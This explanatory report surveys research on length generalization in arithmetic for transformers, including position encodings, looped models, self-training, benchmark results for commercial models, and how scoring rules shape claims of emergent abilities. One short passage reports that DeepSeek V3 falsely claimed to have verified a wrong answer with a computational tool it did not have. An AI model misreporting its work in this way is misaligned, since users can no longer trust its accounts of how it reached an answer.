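McLeish and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, using one graphics card for a day, and tested on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9 percent right. Accuracy rose to 99.1 percent when the architecture also used input injection, which feeds the original addition problem back in at each layer, and looping, which runs the same layers more than once. Both figures are averages over three runs.

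The random start raises the length limit but cannot remove it. If the largest starting position is k and training numbers have up to n digits, their digits can receive positions up to k + n − 1. With k = 101 and n = 20, the limit is 120. Five models that McLeish and colleagues trained this way got at least 95 percent of 120-digit sums right. A 130th digit would get a vector that training had never adjusted.

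A designer can raise k, but the model then rarely trains on the highest positions. With k = 175 and training numbers of up to 40 digits, position 214 appears only when a 40-digit number starts at position 175. The models performed poorly at such high positions, though McLeish and colleagues expect longer training to help.

A model with such a length limit may still use the algorithm on shorter numbers. A calculator with a twelve-digit display also stops at a fixed length, even though it adds with an algorithm. But a person who can add 120-digit numbers does not need new training to add 121-digit numbers.

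The effect of Abacus embeddings is clearer in sorting, where they did better than FIRE on longer numbers, which their designers built them to handle, but did worse than FIRE on longer lists. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings sorted 69 percent of the lists correctly, and models with FIRE sorted 55 percent. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, accuracy was 10 percent with Abacus embeddings and 21 percent with FIRE.

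### Several numbers at once, and multiplication

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses position coupling, which gives the same position number to tokens that the procedure treats alike. This is essentially the same idea as Abacus embeddings. The paper newly combines it with a scratchpad so that a model can add a growing list of numbers.

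For 42 + 39, the model writes 042+039=000>240>180. The numbers after the equals sign are the running totals 0, 42 and 81 with their digits reversed. Every token gets two position numbers. The first gives its column, as before. The second matches each number in the list with the running total it is added to, so 039 and 240 share the same second number, and adding them produces 180. The model therefore adds only two numbers at a time, however long the list is.

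Cho and colleagues trained models to add 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. Their best small model, which had two layers, scored at least 90 percent at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Solving the largest of these problems takes 1,023 correct tokens in a row, including the running totals in the scratchpad, so a score of 90 percent implies about one wrong token in 10,000. Models that used the same scratchpad with either FIRE or no position encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

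The scratchpad for multiplication has two stages. To multiply 37 by 925, the model first writes 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 74 and 37 × 9 = 333, then adds these with the right shifts. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits stayed above 78 percent accuracy on problems as large as 20 digits by 15 digits. Cho and colleagues say that, on the two tasks, the scratchpad extended the models to roughly two to three times the training length. Without it, none of their models could multiply reliably even at the training lengths.

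These scores are medians over at least four runs, so up to half the runs may have done worse. The designers again had to set the highest position number in advance. Cho and colleagues say that the approach works only for tasks whose structure someone can write down, and that their choice of scratchpad relied heavily on intuition.

### Running the same layers again

Labels and column numbers help a model find the digits it needs. Looped transformers address another limit, the fixed number of layers. They apply one block of layers repeatedly and can use more repetitions for longer problems. The universal transformer, an early looped transformer, could also learn when to stop.

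Addition suits this design because repeating one step is enough. For 42 + 39, the step adds each column without carrying, which gives 71, and writes the carries one place to the left, which gives 10. Repeating the step on 71 and 10 gives 81 with no carries left. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* describes a loop of this kind that adds two n-digit binary numbers in n + 1 steps. Training uses only the final answers and the number of steps each problem needs, which the designer supplies.

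Looped transformers have had difficulty learning when to stop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a universal transformer took hardly any more steps on deeper problems, and did no better than chance when it had to follow eight or more links through a network. Running for too many steps can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this "overthinking" and notes that input injection reduces it.

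Kuo and colleagues found a partial remedy for the variation between runs of looped models. With one loop per digit, their 32 runs averaged 22 percent on binary sums longer than those in training, even though the testers used the correct answer to pick the best loop count for each sum. When a model instead learned a random stopping rule during training, the average rose to 45 percent and the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.9 to 2.7 points. On a copying task, however, the same method made the runs more alike but lowered their average from 69 to 43 percent, so agreement between runs can mean that they all settled on the same inadequate method.

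Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internals of looped models to learn why they work beyond the training length and why they eventually fail. One task was to start at an entity in a network and follow a list of relations, such as "employer of" and then "city of". In one of the two designs, the model kept the current entity in a fixed place and moved along the list one relation per loop. It kept doing this on lists longer than any in training, which is good evidence that it had learned a reusable procedure.

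On much longer lists, the model's stored state deteriorated. At steps 12 to 19 of a long list, the model made the right next move only 5.5 percent of the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced its internal state with the one from the same step of a shorter list, that figure rose to 83.6 percent. The model could still carry out the step, but it could no longer keep the state in a form that the step could use. The study also found little sign that models recovered after a mistake.

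A model can also answer long problems correctly without following the intended steps. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies the current value by a given number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by a number such as 50. With 50, if the next multiplier is 25, the result depends only on whether the current value is odd or even, so a model can skip most of the earlier work. Models generalized to longer problems of this kind even though Liang and colleagues could barely detect the earlier intermediate values inside the models. This contradicts the claim in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* that a model which generalizes to longer inputs has truly learned the correct algorithm.

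*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in this line. Its looped model evaluates fully bracketed expressions, such as ((2 + 3) * 4), and gives the last digit of the result. The model counts brackets to find the innermost pairs, evaluates them all at once, substitutes the values, and repeats until no brackets remain. The arithmetic version has 924 parameters. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, it made no errors on 2,800 problems 3 to 30 levels deep, some more than 18,000 tokens long.

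All ten runs on arithmetic reached this solution, as did nine of ten on each of two other tasks. Unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, training loss indicated whether a run would generalize. Runs that reached zero loss generalized perfectly, because the design leaves almost no room for a method that fits shallow expressions but fails on deep ones. The brackets alone did not make the task easy. With the same brackets, training and number of steps, ordinary looped transformers fell from accuracy as high as 100 percent at depth two to between 10 and 23 percent at depth three, where guessing would score 10 percent.

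But the designers had built in the steps for counting brackets and isolating each innermost pair, along with the rule for stopping. The model learned which symbols are brackets and the result of each single operation. Ito and colleagues also say that the design does not directly support long addition with carries, the problem this line of research began with.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, November 2026) tested a more ordinary looped model on tracking five colored balls through a series of swaps. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, the model scored 91 percent on 11 to 19 swaps, compared with 28 percent for a transformer without loops that used about as much computation. Looping extended the range considerably, but there was still a limit, since a larger looped model scored 35 percent on 20 to 40 swaps and near zero on 40 to 80.

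### Four tests for having learned the algorithm

Nearly every successful fix handles much of the task of finding the right digits and putting them in order. The models still had to learn to use this help. In Zhou and colleagues' failed runs, the models had labels for every column but could not follow them through 90 digits.

Teachers tell children to line up the columns and start from the right, so it would be unfair to require a model to discover the procedure unaided. A better question is how freely the model can use what it has learned, and four tests address that.

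1. **No ceiling.** Accuracy should not collapse at a length that the designer chose. A gradual decline from occasional slips is acceptable.
2. **Stability across seeds.** Most runs that do well in training should also do well on longer problems.
3. **A changed layout.** The trained model should cope with extra spaces, different padding or a missing label.
4. **Transfer.** Learning one task should help with a related one, with little new training.

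| Fix | Ceiling | Seeds | Changed layout | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' recipe | 102 labels | very uneven | no test; needs its labels | no test |
| Abacus embeddings | set by k | consistent in 3 to 5 runs | some evidence, for looped models | method helps with subtraction, partly with sorting |
| Position coupling with scratchpad | set in advance | medians only | works without padding after retraining | method works for multiplication, with a new scratchpad |
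| Ordinary looped models | none built in, but accuracy fades | uneven unless training varies the loop count | strongly dependent on format | method works on several tasks |
| Ito and colleagues' model | none found | 28 of 30 runs succeed | needs full brackets | method works on three tasks, not long addition |

Zhou and colleagues' recipe fails the first test, as do the Abacus embeddings. Their list has 102 labels, so it can't give every digit of a 103-digit number a different label. The longest numbers they tested had 100 digits, just under this limit.

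*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest failure caused by layout. They trained a model with relative encoding on sums of up to five digits, padding each number with blanks to a fixed width of 50. The model stayed accurate far beyond five digits, but its accuracy dropped abruptly at exactly 50. Every training example had blanks between the two numbers, and a 50-digit number leaves no room for them. The model had come to rely on the blanks, although they have nothing to do with addition.

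McLeish and colleagues trained some models with random padding and tested them without it, and the looped models kept their high accuracy. The test layout was new to them, but it was also tidier than the one they had learned from. Jung and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they described each swap in several tokens instead of one. A looped model could still learn the training lengths perfectly, but it scored 0.3 percent on 11 to 19 swaps. Each format had its own separately trained model, so the comparison shows how much the method depends on format. It doesn't test one model on an unfamiliar format, though such a model would probably do no better.

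McLeish, Cho, Ito and their colleagues each show that a method works on several tasks, but they mostly train a new model for each task. This is evidence that the method is general, not that a model which can add has learned something it can use on other tasks. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) cites the closest evidence of such transfer, an earlier experiment in which a model that had already learned addition quickly became accurate at both addition and subtraction. Nevermann and Gros trained their own models on two copying tasks together. With the position encoding that most commercial models use, adding the second task mostly hurt performance on unfamiliar distances. With the other encodings, it helped in some ranges and hurt in others.

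No fix passes all four tests. Ito and colleagues' model comes closest, but its design contains most of the procedure. With Abacus embeddings, the designer supplied only the column each digit belongs to, and standard training was enough to extend addition from 20 digits to 120 in every reported run. Those models seem to have learned to add, though they were told how to line up the numbers. The evidence for learning is weaker for Zhou and colleagues' recipe, because its results depended so much on the seed, and position changes alone did not help Shintani's tiny models at all.

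### What the three kinds of forecaster can take from this

Transformers can learn to do sums much longer than those in training, though in 2023 a skeptic could reasonably have expected them to fail. Zhou and colleagues concluded that nothing in the design prevents length generalization, and later results support them. Skeptics have a stronger case about how models learn the method. In these experiments, examples of correct sums did not by themselves teach a model to line up long numbers, and people who knew the method had to build it in. The competence of Sabbaghi and colleagues' model also depended on an incidental feature of the layout, whereas a child who has learned to add on squared paper can still add on plain paper.

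Forecasters who extrapolate trends can cite how quickly these results improved. Studies from 2023 mostly extended addition to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training length. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reached 2.5 times and McLeish and colleagues reached six times. But larger models had almost nothing to do with this improvement. These fixes also don't explain why commercial models got better at arithmetic. McLeish and colleagues tried their fix only on models that do arithmetic and sorting, and did not test whether it works alongside ordinary language.

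The task-by-task view predicted this kind of fix, a change of format or design that solves one family of problems and does little for others. Its proponents can now also ask, about any new failure, whether someone can write down which parts of the input belong together and in what order to use them. Any schoolteacher can do this for addition, but nobody can do it for judging a research proposal, so the same approach would have nothing to encode there.

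## General methods, and what today's models can multiply

Column labels and bracket counters help with one family of problems, and someone who already knew the procedure had to design them. The second question that divides the three views is whether only such designs worked on long arithmetic, or whether the general methods developers use for other tasks worked too. If general methods were enough, developers may be able to fix the next failure without a specialist, as trend-based forecasters expect. Researchers have tried having a model write out its steps, training it on its own answers, and training it on related tasks.

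### Writing out the steps

In 2022, neither larger models nor more training solved the problem. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) four versions of Google's LaMDA language model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Like carrying in arithmetic, parity requires the model to pass a running result from one place to the next. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings had 3 to 40. The models did well at the lengths they had trained on and badly at others, and the largest failed in the same way as the smallest.

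In another version of the test, every string had 30 bits, of which 10 to 20 were 1s during training. The model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. It seemed to count all the 1s at once and then base its answer on the total, which doesn't work for totals that weren't in the training data.

Fine-tuning the models to write down the running result after each bit didn't solve the problem. On longer strings, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which training had covered many times. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models were attending to the wrong part of the input, much as models that add long numbers attend to the wrong digits.

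Showing the model examples without further training worked much better. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about people who flip a coin or leave it alone, and put a few short worked solutions in the prompt. The largest LaMDA, with 128 billion parameters, could extend the pattern of a three-step example to 20 steps. It did better still after fine-tuning on problems that came with worked examples, and its error rate per step then stayed roughly constant throughout the solution. Someone who knows a procedure and occasionally slips would also make errors at a roughly constant rate, so this result counts against the skeptical reading, at least for coin flips.

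The method was less successful on a second task, finding the final value of a variable in a short program. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt was no better on this task than fine-tuning without them. Anil and colleagues suspect that such examples help only when a model's initial training has already taught it most of the skill.

Written steps help because they let a transformer do more processing in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows for a single token. If a six-layer model writes 200 tokens of working before its answer, each token goes through all six layers and then becomes input for the next token. The model can therefore apply up to 1,200 layers of processing in sequence before the answer begins. The written tokens also store intermediate results that the model can use later through attention.

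Each step still has to be small enough for the model to do in one go. The model in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* could add two numbers almost perfectly but failed when it had to sum as many as nine products in a single line. For 983 × 43, the products are 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. If the model had written a running total after each term (38,700, then 41,900, and so on to 42,269), it would have had to add only two numbers at a time.

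### Training on its own answers

The scratchpads in these experiments came from people. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, asked how far a model could get by labeling its own training data. They used an ordinary transformer with 14 million parameters, without column labels or any position encoding, and wrote the numbers in reversed format. The procedure went like this:

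1. Train the model on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers.
2. Have it answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits, one more than it has trained on.
3. Add these sums and the model's answers to the training data without checking them, and train it further, drawing half the examples from the newest batch.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy, which takes 84 rounds at one digit a round. By then it had trained on 99-digit sums, so it was strictly extrapolating by only one digit, but nobody had given it correct answers to sums longer than 16 digits. The procedure replaces one large extrapolation, which ordinary transformers fail at, with many small ones that they can manage. The steps also became easier as the rounds went on, because the model could handle more and more digits beyond its training data.

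Mistakes can accumulate. A model that trains on wrong 17-digit answers gets worse at 18 digits, and training on its 18-digit answers then makes it worse at 19. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If each round kept all earlier errors and added errors to 2 percent of the remaining correct answers, about 18 percent would be right after 84 rounds.

Reversed addition escaped this without any checking, but harder tasks did not:

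| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | none | nearly perfect at 100 digits |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | none | collapse after a few rounds |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | length | over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | none | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits after 7 rounds |
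| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | length and voting | nearly perfect on 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | voting | success on paths of up to 30 moves |

Neither filter uses the correct answers. Most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped a step, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. To filter multiplication answers by vote, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31 percent of the time on average, but 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were right.

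Voting works because each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that err independently rarely make the same mistake. The 6.7 percent of accepted answers that were wrong must come largely from errors the models shared, which voting cannot catch.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the training data. Wrong answers that resembled the model's own mistakes, with digits missing or off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. It tended to memorize the wrong answers it had trained on but could still do well on new sums, as if it had learned the bad examples as exceptions.

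Lee and colleagues applied the method to versions of Llama with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which had already been trained on ordinary text. Both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small model did, and the 3-billion-parameter version extrapolated best. Size had hardly mattered for the fixes designed for arithmetic, but here both size and the earlier training on ordinary text seem to have helped, which is better evidence for the trend-based view.

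But a person still set the schedule. Going straight from five-digit to six-digit multiplication gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues added one digit at a time to one of the two numbers. With a faster schedule, the model reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but that schedule chose new sizes by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. People also wrote the problems and chose the format of the written steps. Without those steps, the method could not start, because the model failed on products only slightly longer than those it had been trained on.

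The task-by-task view ties progress to answers that a computer can check. In the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues tried a program that tested every move, and voting between models did about as well. If agreement between models can often replace a checker, models can practice on more tasks than that view suggests. Training still requires deciding which tasks are slightly harder than the last ones. For sums, difficulty can be measured by the number of digits, but Lee and colleagues say that defining it for mathematics in general, or for ordinary language, remains an open question.

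### Learning length from a related task

General models learn thousands of tasks together, so they might pick up the ability to handle long sums from another task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extrapolation by Association* by training a small transformer on short examples of one task and longer examples of another. For instance, they trained it on addition problems with up to 16 digits and subtraction problems with up to 32.

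| Short task | Longer task | Did the extra length carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | no |
| Addition | subtraction | yes, in some runs |
| Addition | adding without carries, and marking where carries occur | yes, in some runs |
| Addition | copying the first number | no |
| Copying a string | reversing a string | no |
| Tracing a search through a maze | finding the shortest path | yes, in some runs |

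Copying the first number of a sum gave the model plenty of practice with long inputs but didn't help with addition. To help, the second task has to share part of the procedure for addition. Cai and colleagues also found that as the ability to handle longer inputs transferred from one task to the other, the two tasks relied more on the same attention heads, the units that determine which tokens to combine.

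These gains were fragile. All five runs for each pair used the same data and differed only in their starting values, yet only some generalized well. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training. It stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither task had training examples. The method worked best when the lengths of the two tasks' longest examples differed by no more than a factor of two.

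Joint training can also hurt performance, and it mostly did in Nevermann and Gros's copying experiment when models used the position encoding common in commercial models. Cai and colleagues, however, found more transfer with rotary encoding, which many modern models use, than with no position encoding. So the choice of tasks probably matters more than the encoding, and nobody yet has a theory that predicts which pairs of tasks will help each other.

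In their experiment most relevant to general models, Cai and colleagues took copies of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter language model, from different points in its initial training on text and code. They then taught each copy to add in reversed format, which none could do beforehand. The longer a copy's initial training had run, the better it extrapolated to longer sums. The same held for mazes written with symbols the model had never seen.

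The experiments with special designs lacked this kind of transfer. The result suggests that general training builds some reusable mechanisms for handling long inputs, which skeptics would not predict. But it comes from one small model and two artificial tasks, so it is weak evidence about how much the rest of a commercial model's training contributes to its arithmetic.

### The record since 2024

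The dated results for general models show a large improvement, although the tests are uneven:

| Date | Tester | Models | Result on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Deng | GPT-4o | struggled with four-digit numbers |
| October 2024 | Deng | o1 | struggled beyond nine digits |
| May 2025 | Anand | about 50 models | best scores 6 out of 7; none marked right on the nine-digit product |
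| June 2026 | Anand | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 | 35 out of 35, up to nine digits |
| October 2026 | Mohsenvand | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | every product right, up to 20 digits |

Yuntian Deng reported the first two results in a University of Waterloo interview of 18 October 2024. He warned that high benchmark scores could lead people to rely on these systems for problems unlike any the systems were trained on.

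S. Anand's informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, consists of only seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, Anand published one result per model for each problem in *Are LLMs any good at mental math*. OpenAI's o3, o1-mini, o4-mini and o3-mini (the last at its high-effort setting) scored best. GPT-4o correctly multiplied two six-digit numbers. Deng had seen it struggle with four digits, and one correct product is not enough to contradict him.

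Some of the correct answers may also have come from memory. Five Llama models got 12,345 × 6,789 right but missed the shorter 1,234 × 5,678. A model that was calculating would be more likely to fail on the longer problem, so these models had probably seen its answer in their training data. Numbers made of consecutive digits are common in examples online, and five of Anand's seven problems use only such numbers.

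The answer key for the hardest problem was slightly wrong. The product is about 122 quadrillion, but JavaScript, which computed the key, stores ordinary numbers exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. A model that gave the exact product may therefore have been marked wrong. Anand corrected the key for the June 2026 update but did not retest the older models, so we can't be sure that every May 2025 model failed the nine-digit problem. The seven-digit problem, which only OpenAI's reasoning models solved in May 2025, is a safer comparison because JavaScript can store its product exactly.

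A score of 35 out of 35 means five correct answers on each of the same seven problems. A model that got the nine-digit product right only 55 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of getting it right all five times. Other recent models scored lower, with Qwen 3.7 Plus at 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite at 10. The claim that language models can now multiply was therefore true of only some models in mid-2026.

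*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026), a much larger study, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families on 10,000 multiplication problems. It measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in both numbers by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16, and for two five-digit numbers without zeros it gives 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems with a difficulty above 100. The models could read the numbers from text, images or sound with over 99 percent accuracy, so the errors came from the calculation.

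Both results can be right. The study included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed on everything longer than 12,345 × 6,789 in Anand's May 2025 test. Results for a whole family of models are also weak evidence of how well its best model does when it works through a problem at length.

### A controlled test with open models

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a test large enough to show patterns that seven problems cannot. They gave eight reasoning models, all free to download, addition and multiplication problems with numbers of 1 to 10 digits. Half the problems were in base 10 and half in base 7, where each place is worth seven times the one to its right. In base 7, 5 × 4 is written 26, meaning two sevens and a six. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of operation, base and length,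 for a total of 512,000 answers.

Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once in its 32 attempts. Base 7 multiplication was by far the hardest task, with an average of 40 percent of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. Column multiplication works the same way in base 7 as in base 10, and base 7 has fewer digit products to learn. A model with a general procedure and a base 7 multiplication table should therefore do about as well in base 7 as in base 10.

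This is close to the test a skeptic would want, a known procedure in an unfamiliar setting. The result favors the skeptics' claim that performance depends heavily on familiarity. However, a model may convert the numbers to base 10, multiply, and convert the product back, which is a sound method but adds many steps that can go wrong. The models tested also have at most 120 billion parameters and are smaller than the ones that got every 20-digit product right, so the leading models might do much better in base 7.

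Frequent slips alone could account for most of one steep drop in the results, even though the drop looks like a sign of a missing rule. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model failed on 6 percent of three-digit base 7 multiplication problems and 74 percent of four-digit ones. Three-digit multiplication takes 9 digit products, and four-digit multiplication takes 16. If the model gets each digit product right with the same probability at both lengths, its three-digit failure rate implies that it should fail on about 67 percent of the four-digit problems.

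That estimate treats all problems of one length as equally hard, but some are evidently much harder than others. The 14-billion-parameter version got 14 percent of six-digit base 7 products right on the first attempt. If every product had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 99 percent of them within 32 attempts, but it solved 84 percent.

### Why the models improved

Between GPT-4o and the models of October 2026, companies changed several things at once. They trained models to reason, let them write far more before answering, probably trained them on more arithmetic, and gave many of them a calculator or a way to run code.

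#### Reasoning training and longer working

The first two changes are hard to separate, because a large effect of reasoning training is that models write out more steps. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose smoothly with more computing power, both during training and while answering.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learns to imitate a mixture of multiplication examples, some with the full working and others with only the question and the answer. The model is right when it writes out the working and guesses when it doesn't. A guess at the product of two four-digit numbers is correct about once in 100 million attempts.

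Suppose a tenth of the examples include working. The model will then get about 100 of 1,000 attempts right, and practically all of those will include working. Rewarding correct answers therefore teaches it to write out the working every time. Its score rises from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, though it has learned nothing new about multiplication. Someone watching only the score would think the model had suddenly gained an ability.

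Anand's results from May 2025 only partly fit this account. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the seven-digit problem at high effort but not at its normal setting, as we would expect if more working helps. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the same four problems with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved two problems while DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model solved five. Each problem was attempted only once, so some of these differences are surely luck, but the results don't support the idea that any reasoning training is enough.

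The written working also shows what kind of mistake o3-mini made. To multiply by 98,766, it sensibly tried to rewrite that number as a subtraction from 100,000, but it subtracted 234 instead of 1,234 and didn't go back to check. Every later step was correct, so the final answer was wrong by exactly 1,234,567 × 1,000. This failure isn't evidence that the model didn't know how to multiply, because the only error was in the subtraction.

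Longer working can also plausibly explain how models multiply two 20-digit numbers. This takes 400 single-digit multiplications, and Mohsenvand's token limit allowed about 80 tokens for each. That is enough for a model to write out the whole calculation and check much of it, but it doesn't show that the models did so.

Models can still be less accurate with longer numbers after every stage of post-training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports addition accuracy between 97.7 and 99.6 percent with two-digit numbers, and lower accuracy with four and six digits.

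#### More arithmetic data

We know least about the third change because the companies do not publish their training data. Somani (2024), in unfinished notes from May 2024, found that GPT-4o got only about 60 percent of arithmetic problems right without a calculator. Somani guessed from how consistently the model set out its steps that it had been specially trained in long multiplication. If so, such training began before the reasoning models appeared and was not enough on its own.

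Extra data would be easy to make, because a short program can produce any number of worked multiplications. Somani notes that even small transformers can easily learn arithmetic with up to 20 digits if they train on enough of it. Familiarity could also explain the gap between base 10 and base 7 in Liu and colleagues' results, but so could the extra steps of conversion. Not knowing what the models trained on is a bigger problem for skeptics than for the other two groups, because only skeptics need to know whether a model has extended a rule beyond its examples.

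#### Calculators and code

A language model can get the right answer to 457 × 368 by sending it to a calculator and copying the result. That is enough for most users, but it shows that the model can recognize a multiplication problem and use a tool, not that it can carry out a long procedure itself.

In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

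A model's written account of its work is poor evidence of whether it used a tool. In Anand's test, DeepSeek V3 gave several conflicting answers to the seven-digit problem, then wrote that it had checked the result with a "reliable computational tool". It had no such tool, and the answer was wrong.

Patterns in the errors are more reliable evidence of whether a model did the arithmetic itself. GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, and Bie and colleagues trace this to its tokenizer, which splits numbers into groups of three digits. A calculator would be equally accurate with 63 and 64 digits, so GPT-5 must have been doing most of these sums itself. The errors on very long sums in Mohsenvand's test suggest that those models were not simply passing the sums to a program either, though a system can also miscopy a program's long result.

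Tools are also a very powerful general method. Writing short programs helps with far more than arithmetic, and a forecast of what AI systems will do at work should include it. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or targeted training could probably fix addition, but they doubt that correcting weaknesses one at a time will produce a reliable general system. Their objection is stronger against targeted training than against code, since one tool covers every procedure that someone can program. Code doesn't help with tasks that nobody can write a program for, so a forecaster has to know how well the model does those without it.

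## How the scoring rule makes progress look gradual or sudden

In two years, the best general models went from struggling with four-digit products to getting every 20-digit product right in one test. The three views also disagree about whether a forecaster could have predicted such a change. If abilities arrive without warning, today's failures are a poor guide to what next year's models can do. But some leaps come from the scoring, because a rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden.

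### From single digits to whole answers

Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and that a mistake in one digit doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that two digits are both right is p × p, and the chance that all n digits are right is

exact match = pⁿ.

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length at which the model gets half its answers right:

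half-length = ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1.

| Each digit right | 5 digits | 20 digits | 100 digits | Half-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 digits |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 digits |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 digits |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent is a gain of less than one point, but it lets the model handle numbers ten times as long.

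Now suppose that each new model makes half as many mistakes per digit as the one before, which is perfectly steady progress:

| Model | Digits right | 5-digit answers right | 100-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 42% | practically none |
| Second | 92% | 66% | 0.02% |
| Third | 96% | 82% | 1.7% |
| Fourth | 98% | 90% | 13% |
| Fifth | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| Sixth | 99.5% | 98% | 61% |

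On five-digit answers, the models seem to make ordinary progress that is slowing down. On 100-digit answers, the same models seem to make no progress at first, and then their accuracy rises from 2 to 61 percent within three generations.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of its examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion.

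Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had probably created the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow. In their main case, GPT-3 arithmetic, they scored the same answers from four models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in two ways. Performance jumped with model size under exact match, but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. If a model gets each of n digits right independently with probability p, its expected number of wrong digits is n(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate per digit, while its chance of an exact match is pⁿ.

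They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than chance. A short test would miss this, because the second model in the table above would answer only about one 100-digit problem in 4,000 correctly.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit when the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. That share would be high anyway if testers score most tasks in these ways. Schaeffer and colleagues found better evidence that the scoring rule matters when they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by how far its probabilities were from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. Under the original multiple-choice rule, a model that raises the right option from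 20 to 34 percent gets no credit if another option is at 35 percent, but a small further increase can earn it full credit.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they could not use that improvement to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Jason Wei, the paper's first author, later defended the idea of emergence in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. He would value a gradual measure that predicted exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. In one task, writing words in phonetic symbols, even the loss changed abruptly.

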